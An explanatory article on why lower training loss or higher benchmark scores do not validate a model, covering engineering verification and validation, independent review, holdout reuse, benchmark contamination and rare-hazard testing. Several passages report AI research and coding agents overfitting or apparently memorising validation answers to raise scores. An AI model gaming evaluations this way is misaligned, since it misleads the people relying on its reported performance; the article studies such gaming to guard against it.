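# Why improving a model through training is not evidence that it has been validated

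## What is the difference between improving, verifying and validating a model?

In systems engineering, the discipline of planning and building complicated products such as spacecraft, validating a product means showing with objective evidence that it does its intended job acceptably in its intended environment. When machine learning practitioners, who build software from examples, are asked whether a driverless car, a hospital prediction tool or a chatbot is safe, they often answer that its error has fallen, its test score has risen or its last known fault is gone. Systems engineers count all of that as development, and they ask for separate evidence about the finished product.

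### What training does, and what the three data sets are for

Unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, a machine-learning model is a very large formula whose constants, called parameters, are not chosen by hand. To build a model that sorts chest X-rays into those with signs of pneumonia and those without, a developer collects images that doctors have already labelled and starts with parameters set more or less at random. The computer runs an image through the formula, compares the output with the doctor's label and expresses the size of the error as a number, called the loss. It then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the loss, and makes those changes. Training repeats this cycle over thousands or billions of examples to reduce the training loss, which is the average error on the training data.

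A model with enough parameters can get a low training loss by fitting peculiarities of its own examples, or even memorising them, which practitioners call overfitting. To detect it, they hold back some of their data. *Convolutional neural networks*, a 2018 overview for radiologists, describes the usual split into training, validation and test sets. The computer uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters. During development, developers use the validation set to compare candidates, such as a larger network with a smaller one or a later version with an earlier one. They also use it to tune the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not itself learn, such as how big a change to make at each step. Ideally, they use the test set only once, at the end, to measure the model they have chosen.

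Developers hold back two sets of data, even though one would expose overfitting, because choosing the model that scores best on a set tends to make that score too high. Suppose twenty candidate models each have a true accuracy of 90 per cent and are tested on a validation set of 500 images. Chance alone will move their scores by a point or so either way, and if their errors are independent, the best score will be around 92 or 93 per cent. A developer who picks that model will overestimate its accuracy without having done anything wrong. A test set that played no part in the choice gives a fair second measurement. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the hope behind this method as getting "a fresh sample", and warns that reusing the test data undoes the statistical guarantee, at least in theory.

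The European Union's AI Act contains the same distinction. Under its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings, and testing data for "an independent evaluation" to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

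### Verification and validation

Engineers who build things that must not fail distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's Systems Engineering Handbook, defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, which engineers write as "shall" statements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. Engineers judge this against the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the product.

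IEEE 1012, the engineering profession's standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, makes the same distinction. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) calls for verification that the output of each stage of development meets the requirements for that stage, and validation that the product suits its purpose and its users. The best-known formulation is older and comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who wrote an early article on the topic, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his two questions as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

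Verification and validation can look similar and may use the same equipment and person, as two examples from the NASA handbook show. In NASA's *Product Verification*, engineers check the requirement that a pilot shall be able to reach all the controls by having a pilot carry out flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up. In NASA's *Product Validation*, they check the expectation that a pilot can read the controls in low light by putting a pilot in a mock-up with the lights down. If nobody had written a requirement about night flying, the cockpit would pass verification on every requirement, but the pilot would still be unable to read the dials. The handbook treats this outcome as familiar. When a product passes verification but fails validation, it recommends reviewing, among other things, the requirements themselves, the operational scenarios, and the number and skills of the users.

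The computer scientist Steve Easterbrook drafted a guide to verification and validation for NASA's software-checking facility in the 1990s. In *the difference between verification and validation*, Easterbrook (2010) explains that verification checks the software against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what the customer needs. Easterbrook wrote in reply to a reader that failure to validate is the root cause of most software-related accidents, because the software did the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have foreseen. The reply includes no figures, so it is best read as an experienced practitioner's judgement.

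Easterbrook nevertheless advised practitioners to forget the distinction once they had learned it and to think of verification and validation as one toolbox. Easterbrook also considers the common textbook picture, in which validation happens only at the beginning and end of a project, misguided, and the NASA handbook likewise recommends validating early and often. This is sensible advice about how to organise the work. An engineer can use one test for both purposes, and run it in the first month, but still has to answer both of Boehm's questions.

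The second question matters more than usual for learned systems. Safety engineers often picture development as a letter V. Down the left side, a team breaks the system's requirements into increasingly specific ones, and up the right side it assembles the parts and checks them, with verification and validation at each stage. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that machine learning breaks this V-model because machine learning is probabilistic and the V-model calls for rigour. Also, nobody can write out, feature by feature, what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers train a model on pictures. These examples stand in for the detailed requirements, so verification has few "shall" statements to check and is limited in what it can establish.

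### One word with several meanings

When machine-learning developers report a good "validation" result, they usually mean that the model scored well on data used to help choose it. An engineer, a doctor or a member of the public may take this to mean that someone has checked the finished product and found it fit for use.

In *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) examined how 201 papers used the word. The papers were about deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) for diagnosis from medical images, and most dated from 2018. In 118 of them, "validation" referred to tuning alone, in 74 it referred to testing the completed algorithm, and in nine it referred to both. Of the 74 that used it for testing, 20 had no held-out dataset for the test. Kim and colleagues did not examine whether the inconsistency misled readers. But performance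 on suitable external data tends to be lower, often by a large margin, than performance on the internal data used for tuning, so a reader who mistakes a tuning result for an external test result is likely to overestimate the model.

In 2022, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) told manufacturers to be aware of the conflicting interpretations of "validation" and suggested that they avoid using the word for training and tuning. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) repeats the warning and lists "verification and validation" as the step after "model building and tuning" in a device's life cycle.

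Medicine uses "validation" in another sense. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, a 2025 tutorial, recommends "external validation" for a test on an independent dataset, usually from another group of patients, region or facility. This is much closer to what engineers mean by validation, but it still tests only the model. Hospitals use the model as part of a device, with a screen, an alarm and a busy nurse in front of it, so IMDRF separates external validation of the model from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device, its intended user and the workflow.

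### Improvement claims and safety claims

An improvement claim is comparative, meaning that one version of a model scores better than another on some measure, whereas a safety claim is absolute, meaning that the risk of a stated harm in a stated use is below a stated limit.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks, which are shared tests with public rankings, became the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models, so the case for a new algorithm largely depends on beating the previous best score. Comparing scores is a reasonable way to decide which of two methods deserves more research, but it was never designed to show that either is good enough for a particular job.

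Suppose the limit for an automated braking system is one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The old version fails dangerously once per 10,000 hours, and the improved version once per 100,000 hours. The improvement is tenfold, but the new version would still produce about ten dangerous failures per million hours, which is ten times the limit.

If *r*₀ is the old failure rate, *r*₁ the new one and *L* the limit, the improvement claim is *r*₁ < *r*₀ and the safety claim is *r*₁ < *L*. With *r*₀ = 10⁻⁴, *r*₁ = 10⁻⁵ and *L* = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the first inequality holds and the second fails. A larger improvement would not by itself establish the safety claim. A hundredfold improvement would only just bring this system to its limit, and would leave a system that started at one failure per 1,000 hours ten times above it. A system can also get worse and remain within the limit, as when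 its failure rate rises from one in five million hours to one in three million.

If engineers have measured the old rate of the harm in question, *r*₀, under the conditions of intended use, and have measured the ratio of the new rate to the old under the same conditions, they can calculate the new rate, *r*₁. The improvement then contributes to a safety claim. But that claim also depends on the absolute measurement of the old system in real use, which is validation work that a report of the tenfold gain does not contain.

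A safety claim also requires decisions that a developer can put off when claiming only improvement. Someone has to name the harm, describe the use and set the limit. IMDRF notes that whether a medical device's measured performance is adequate depends partly on how serious the patient's condition is and whether other steps in the clinic would catch an error. A model may therefore be acceptable as a first screen ahead of a specialist but unacceptable as the only check, even if its error rate is the same. Easterbrook calls validation "an extremely subjective process", which is fair on this point because people cannot determine how much risk to accept by measurement alone. Once they have set the limit, though, whether the system stays below it is an empirical question.

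### Who does the checking

Engineers have long wanted someone other than the builder to assess that evidence. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) repeats another author's question, "Should a meat inspector work for the packing house?", and quotes Boehm's view that checking works best when the checker is independent of the developer.

A US National Research Council committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's flight software in the early 1990s gives the fullest account of what independence involves. Its chapter, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

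Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Someone new to the work can spot subtle errors that people close to it no longer notice. Reviewers should also have their own tools where possible, because a fault in a shared simulator could hide the same error from both teams. If the teams have to share tools, the committee wants extra tests of those tools.

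Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the one building the software is responsible for the review. The reviewers decide which parts to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which problems need action. The review is most effective when they report their findings to the developers and the system's management at the same time, so that the developers cannot soften the findings before management sees them.

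Financial independence means the developers don't control the review budget. If they did, and the project was running late, they could end an inconvenient review by spending the money elsewhere.

The independence of reviewers varies in practice. For its Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software and another check it. The committee regarded this as the classical form, independent in all three respects. At the other extreme, reviewers sit inside the development team, use its checklists and report to the same level of management. The committee could "only barely" call this independent, and warned that such reviewers may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. A company that gives its reviewers a separate line of management falls between these extremes. Its reviewers keep some technical independence but still share the developers' culture and feel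 the same pressure for profit.

The Air Force told the committee that independent review had found errors which would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that the further the reviewers were from the daily work, the later their findings arrived. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that independent review adds 10 to 18 per cent to development costs. They also cite studies in which detecting errors earlier recovered much or all of the expense. These figures are decades old, come from conventional software and appear in a paper that argues for the practice, so they give little indication of what the same review would cost for a learned model.

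For learned models, the test data must be independent too. Developers use a model's scores to pick the next version, so testing during development changes the model, whereas testing a finished conventional program does not change the program. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a process in which the team prepares two separate datasets, only the training set is available while the model learns, and independent testers must verify the model before deployment. Evidence is fully independent when the process that produced the model did not shape its data, method or judges. An outside auditor with a separate budget who reruns the developer's validation set meets the Shuttle committee's requirements for managerial and financial independence, but the resulting score is still biased upwards because the developers used that set to choose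 the model.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. Safety cases were formally introduced in British nuclear engineering in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and developers are meant to maintain a safety case from the start of development until its system is retired.

An argument that a model is safe can include claims of improvement, but they cannot be its conclusion. Even if the new version fails less often than the old one, and the developer measured this honestly, that result does not establish whether the failures counted are the ones that hurt people, whether they would be as rare in real use, or whether the remaining failure rate is below the limit. The model may already be safe enough, but its developer has not yet given anyone else grounds to believe it.

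## What do a lower training loss and a better test score prove?

Developers usually report progress as a lower training loss or a higher test score. Both are averages over a finite list of examples, and what they prove about any other example depends mostly on whether that list influenced the model.

Statisticians call such an average the empirical loss. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on how to run the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition, define it in this way:

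empirical loss = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here *f* is the model, *n* is the number of examples, each *x* is an input such as an X-ray, each *y* is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The simplest ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the empirical loss is then an error rate. Training loss is the empirical loss on the training data.

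A user of the model needs to know its true loss, which is the average of ℓ over all the examples the model could be given, weighted by how often each would turn up. Statisticians call the source of those examples a distribution. Nobody can calculate the true loss, because nobody has next year's X-rays, so developers estimate it from the examples they have.

### Why training loss is a poor guide to new data

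An average over a sample is a fair estimate if the sample is independent of what is being measured, as in a properly run opinion poll. Training loss does not meet this condition, because training deliberately fits the model to the same examples used to compute the loss.

The extreme case of overfitting is a program that stores 10,000 training X-rays with their labels, looks up any image it receives, and answers "healthy" when it finds no match. Its training loss is zero, but it would miss every new case of pneumonia. Real models fall between this program and a radiologist, and their training loss can fall by the same amount whether they have learned to recognize signs of pneumonia or a mark left by one hospital's scanner.

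A high training loss is more informative than a low one. A model that can't fit even its own training examples is unlikely to do well on new ones, so developers are right to watch the loss during training. But a low loss doesn't show that the model will do well on new examples.

### What one fresh test proves

A fresh held-out test restores the missing condition. If the developer fixes the model first, and then draws test items at random from the distribution, the items cannot have shaped the model. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how far the measured error is likely to stray from the true error. For *k* models, all fixed before anyone looks at the test, Blum and Hardt give the bound as

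chance that any measured error is off by more than ε ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

For one model the bound is 2 × exp(−2ε²*n*). The factor *k* comes from adding up the chances of a bad estimate for each model, which can only overstate the chance that at least one is bad. To get a margin of error, one sets the right-hand side to the risk one will tolerate, δ, and solves for ε:

ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. For a single model, ln 40 is about 3.7, and with 10,000 test items the margin is 1.4 percentage points. A developer who measures an error rate of 5 per cent can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is between 3.6 and 6.4. The margin is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and only 3.0 for a million, because it depends on *k* only through a logarithm. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many items.

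This result is strong because it holds for any model, however large or poorly understood, and supports a claim about the absolute error rate as well as a comparison between two versions. A developer who has run such a test honestly has evidence for both.

The evidence covers only the distribution the test items came from, though, and a model may do much worse elsewhere. It is also too coarse to show that a braking system fails less than once in a million hours, because a margin of 1.4 points amounts to 14,000 failures per million items. Statisticians have sharper formulas for rare failures, but 10,000 items are too few to establish such a low limit with any of them.

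### How repeated looks leak the test into development

The bound also requires the developer to fix every model in advance, and few developers work like that. Most score version 1, change something, score version 2, and build version 3 on whichever did better. The better version scored higher partly because it happened to suit these particular test items, and version 3 keeps whatever made it suit them. After fifty rounds, the model depends on the test items through fifty decisions, although nobody trained on them. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the final score, because the items are no longer independent of the model.

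Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with a contestant who knows nothing at all. The competition has hidden yes-or-no answers, and the contestant submits lists of coin tosses:

1. Each random list scores close to 50 per cent, but luck puts some slightly above and some slightly below.
2. The contestant throws away the lists that scored below 50 per cent. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers a little more often than not.
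3. For each item, the contestant takes a majority vote of the remaining lists and submits the result. The small agreements add up.

Blum and Hardt prove that the measured error of this final entry falls below one half by an amount that grows as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of looks and *n* is the number of test items. On a 10,000-item test, 1,000 random lists would give a final score of about 57 per cent and 10,000 lists about 71 per cent, although true accuracy is 50 per cent in both cases. The final score after 1,000 looks is therefore about seven points too high, whereas the margin of error for 1,000 models fixed in advance would have been 2.3 points. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 scored labels, the leaderboard score was strongly biased, but the same entry scored no better than chance on 8,000 labels that the leaderboard did not use.

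That contestant is cheating, but *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result for an analyst who is only being careful. The experiment used 10,000 records as a training set and another 10,000 as a holdout set, the paper's term for held-out test data. Each record consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a label assigned by coin toss. The analyst looks for columns of numbers that correlate with the label in the training set, then, as a precaution, checks each correlation on the holdout set and drops any column where the two sets disagree. The final classifier combines the 500 remaining columns with the strongest training correlations.

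The data contained no real pattern, yet the classifier scored over 63 per cent on both the training set and the holdout set. On fresh records it scored 50 per cent. As a precaution, the analyst had kept only the columns that looked predictive in both sets, but they did so by luck, and selecting them fitted the classifier to both sets. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the same data in different ways, would not have prevented this overfitting. A reader of the analyst's report would have been reassured by the matching scores.

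### Limiting what the developer learns from each look

Using a new test set for every evaluation would remedy this, but it soon becomes expensive. Both 2015 papers propose cheaper remedies that reduce how much information about the test set reaches the developer.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a rule for releasing scores. The organiser compares each new entry with the best score so far. If the entry beats that score by more than a set step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. With a step of one percentage point, the published best can change only about a hundred times, however many entries arrive. This limits the number of possible histories of the competition. Within each history the models can be treated as fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with the number of histories in place of *k*.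 The resulting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. The drawback is that contestants get no accurate score for an entry that isn't a clear improvement.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, suits an analyst who wants to ask many kinds of question. The analyst may use the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, and the program returns the holdout answer with a little random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the analyst needs a new holdout set. On the coin-toss data, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery, and when the researchers planted 20 weakly informative columns, the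 analyst still found a good classifier. However, its answers could be up to four points off, and the researchers ran it with looser settings than their proof requires.

Software agents can now check results against a test set thousands of times without a person involved, which makes the problem more pressing. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, for 200 rounds, reusing one evaluation set throughout. They then checked every accepted change against 50,000 examples kept out of the search. Under some acceptance rules, up to 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes did not improve the program. Their own rule, REUSE, reveals to the proposing model only which candidate won, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. Every change it accepted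 was a real improvement, and its final program scored within 0.04 points of the best rival.

REUSE requires substantially more evidence in later rounds. Suppose an evaluation set has 10,000 tasks, each round tests eight candidates, the overall risk of error is 5 per cent, and versions differ on one task in twenty. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about 0.8 of a point in the first round, and about 2.2 points by round 100 if five changes have already been accepted. Even then, REUSE supports only the claim that each accepted version improves on the one before it.

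### Why the ImageNet rankings survived

The most heavily reused tests are still useful, even though theory suggests that so much reuse should have made them useless by now. This is the best argument for developers who trust their benchmarks.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. Most of them used its official validation set both to develop their models and to test them. Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to label them under the original instructions. They ran old and new models on both sets.

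| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images | Rank on original images | Rank on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Chance in which new images were drawn could explain at most about one point. Overfitting to the old test through reuse, which they call the adaptivity gap, does not fit the results well. It should have hurt the later models most, because researchers had tuned those against the test for longest, but the later models tended to lose slightly less, and each point gained on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. The remaining part is a difference between the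 two sets of images. When the team rebuilt the test from only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracies, so the team concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 scored entries from 200 teams. The worst case is possible, but ordinary researchers seem to stay far from it.

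Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Winning methods in machine learning tend to be short lists of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. Few methods can be described in a dozen words, so choosing among them can't build much information about the test set into the model. They tested this with AI research agents on eight datasets. One agent searched for a good model using a validation set, and another condensed its method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent, given only the prompt and the training data, largely matched the original performance. In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each attempt beat its previous best, and did about as well as with full scores. With 50 attempts, up to seven improvements and 5,000 validation items,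 that restriction gives a guaranteed margin of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

The same agents overfitted readily when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on untouched data. A benchmark therefore remains reliable after reuse when the people or programs using it are looking for good methods, but may not when they are looking for a good score. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which they were looking for. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports this difficulty. After a first study in which coding agents had optimised a score on recordings of Quran recitation, the researchers could not tell whether the agents had found better algorithms or memorised the answers. For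 a second study, they held back 107 items, removed the expected answers from the error reports that the agents could read, and did the final scoring themselves.

The ImageNet result is less reassuring for a safety claim, which depends on the absolute error rate. The models kept their ranking on the new photographs, which supports claims that one model improves on another, but their error rates changed. The best model's error rate rose from 17 to 28 per cent, although the researchers had chosen photographs as similar to the originals as they could. That increase is many times larger than Hoeffding's margin for a test of that size. A hospital or carmaker relying on the original figure would have badly underestimated the number of mistakes to expect, even though it had bought one of the best models available.

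### Choosing the best of many private attempts

Companies that sell language models have strong reasons to look for a good score. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard founded in 2023, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating. Since visitors can bring new questions every day, nobody can memorise the test in advance, which should make the Arena hard to overfit.

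Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests and found that the organisers let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4. As with the twenty equally good candidates, the best score comes out too high by luck, but here readers cannot correct for it because the other scores are not published. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one the company offered to customers. If the two differed, even a perfectly fair rating would be evidence about a different model from the one customers use.

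They also found that companies could collect the Arena's questions and votes and train on them. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In a controlled experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, and the model's win rate on a test set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They interpreted this as overfitting to the Arena. Some of the gain may be real skill at the kind of question Arena visitors ask, but that skill is of little use to a buyer with other questions.

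Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the Arena showed its models too rarely. They disclose this, and also that Cohere launched private variants of its own for the study. They mainly recommend that the organisers publish every score and allow no retractions, which would remove the selection effect no matter who benefits from it.

### Test questions in the training data

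Reusing a test gradually leaks information about it. A language model's training data can also contain an entire test, because developers train on enormous amounts of public text and code, and many tests are public. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated test was never held out from the model, so Hoeffding's bound does not hold even the first time developers use the test.

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem is a real bug report from an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Companies routinely quoted their scores when launching new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had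 stopped reporting scores and advised others to do the same.

OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the problem text word for word. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI also found signs that exposure affects scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, though the description did not. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the setting from a later version of the software.

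This evidence shows that the models had seen some of the problems. It is harder to determine how many points of any score come from that exposure. OpenAI gives no figure, though it concludes that gains on the test increasingly reflect exposure. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which human experts reveal each problem description to the model piece by piece, with no access to the code, and record whether the model supplies specific details they have not yet shown it.

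Contamination inflates scores, but the benchmark also had faults that lowered them. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found that 59.4 per cent had serious defects, usually tests that rejected correct solutions. That figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because the audit covered suspicious cases, but it means that at least 16 per cent of all 500 problems were defective. A higher score on such a benchmark may mean that the new model programs better, or that it has learned the details that the faulty tests happen to require.

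OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15 to 24 per cent. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the fault that engineers in OpenAI's audit picked most often was weak tests, which could raise a model's score by letting an incomplete fix pass. Faults that raise scores are more dangerous than faults that lower them for a company that wants to rely on the software its model writes.

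*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 problems. The leading systems now solve almost all of the problems that remain. Much of their ability is clearly real, because remembering the old faults would not help on a corrected test. But the fixes were public before the developers trained these models, and the paper states that its safeguards cannot rule out memorisation during training.

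As with ImageNet, the rankings may be more reliable than the scores. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined a benchmark of 98 longer programming tasks and found that 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that the description never gave and the agent could not infer. Agents failed 80.6 per cent of units of work with such a hidden requirement, against 48.4 per cent of comparable units without one. Removing the affected tests changed the scores but left the leaderboard's order largely the same.

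Rankings can also change when the questions are private. Antipov (2026) reports in *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?*, a Russian trade-press article from late November, that the best agent solved only 60 per cent of tasks built on unpublished code, and that a DeepSeek model beat Anthropic's Opus and Fable. This single result may reflect the choice of tasks as much as any contamination of the public tests.

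Benchmark builders have responded by writing new problems and keeping them secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses 100 tasks that experts wrote for it, keeps 76 of them private and checks them for similarity against 93 public datasets. But outsiders cannot inspect private questions for the faults that OpenAI found in public ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore asks that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes the results of leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned subset of the problems.

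### Setting aside fresh evidence for each repair

In principle, developers can avoid all of these failures by keeping some evidence out of the development process until they have finished making choices. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that withholds evidence in this way when repairing individual faults.

EvalRx splits a set of labelled test cases into an exploration set and a sealed confirmation set before any analysis. AI agents search the exploration set for patterns in the model's errors, propose a cause, and write down a test of that cause before running it. They then try repairs, starting with the least invasive, such as rewording an instruction to the model, and retrain only with a person's approval. After they choose a repair, the system fixes the repair and the criteria for success before opening the confirmation set. It then runs the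 repaired and unrepaired models on the same confirmation cases, and accepts the repair if the gain is large enough and the damage to other behaviour stays within a limit set beforehand. Each further round of repair needs a fresh confirmation set. The system also compares each new version with the original model, to catch a gradual decline that a series of small gains could hide.

In one trial, a small model from Google's Gemma family was misreading charts. The agents' repair made it transcribe the chart before answering, and accuracy on the held-out cases rose from 49.2 to 79.7 per cent. The repair fixed 45 answers and broke six. If it had made no real difference, a split at least that lopsided would come up about once in a hundred million tries, so the improvement is beyond reasonable doubt. The model's accuracy after the repair is much less certain. The percentages imply a test of 128 cases,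 for which Hoeffding's margin on a single score is 12 points either way, so the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 68 and 92 per cent.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They had too few examples for a separate selection set, so they chose repairs on the same exploration cases that had suggested them, which may favour repairs tailored to those cases. They tested at most one accepted repair for each model and task, so nobody has yet tried the rule about fresh evidence for every round over a long series of repairs. The test cases came from public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training. EvalRx issues a record called a health card with each repair, and the team states that the card is evidence for technical review and does not certify that the model is safe.

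## Why can a model pass a clean test and still fail in use?

If a developer keeps a held-out test unused until the model is finished, then runs it once, the score estimates the model's average error on similar inputs without the bias that comes from reuse or contamination. The model may still be unsafe. Rare events barely affect an average, the test may lack situations that matter, models with the same score may behave differently outside the test, and the developer may have measured something other than the harm.

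### How an average hides a rare hazard

Imagine two vision models for a driverless car, and a hazard, say a person lying in the road, that appears in one scene out of 100,000. Model A makes a mistake in 2 per cent of ordinary scenes but always handles the hazard correctly. Model B makes a mistake in only 1 per cent of ordinary scenes but fails whenever the hazard appears. Their average error rates are:

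Model A: (0.99999 × 2%) + (0.00001 × 0%) ≈ 2.000%

Model B: (0.99999 × 1%) + (0.00001 × 100%) ≈ 1.001%

B's average error is about half of A's, so a developer who goes by the average will choose B. B fails completely at the hazard, but this adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to its average error.

A test of 10,000 scenes would probably not reveal the problem. The chance that it contains no hazard at all is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90 per cent. Even if a person in the road does appear, B's mistakes rise only from about 100 to about 101, still far below A's 200. The test would need about 300,000 scenes to have a 95 per cent chance of including the hazard even once. Yet a fleet that meets a million scenes a day would encounter it about ten times daily.

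Whether A is the safer model depends on how much harm the ordinary mistakes cause. In 100,000 scenes, B makes about 1,000 fewer ordinary mistakes than A and one more mistake at the hazard. A is much safer if an ordinary mistake means misjudging the colour of a parked van, but B may be safer if one ordinary mistake in a few hundred causes a crash. The average doesn't show which model is safer, because it gives every mistake the same weight.

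Training tends to produce models like B. Training loss is also an average, so a small gain on common scenes can outweigh a total failure on a rare one. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that learning can reach a low overall error by sacrificing performance on rare cases.

Testing a hazard separately can reveal this kind of failure, but only if somebody has listed the hazard. A hundred staged scenes with a dummy in the road would reveal model B's failure. On public roads, however, hazards may be too numerous to find one by one.

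### From a limit on the system to a requirement on the model

A separate test also needs a pass mark, which engineers can work out from the harm a failure would cause. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft warning system. As the plane taxis, a neural network detects No Entry signs in video from a forward-facing camera, and the system alerts the crew if they are approaching one. The crew should see the sign anyway, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety study had divided that allowance among the parts of the system. Pai uses its figures to set a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the sign detector, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

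The next step is to find how many individual images the network may get wrong. The system examines 12 images as the plane approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six. It therefore fails only when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in any one image, and misses are independent of each other, then

chance of failing to confirm the sign = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up for *i* = 7 to 12

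where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* at 10 per cent, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, comfortably inside the limit. It reaches the limit when *p* is about 12.4 per cent. Pai therefore requires that the network miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of test images, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that a test of this needs about 26,400 independent images.

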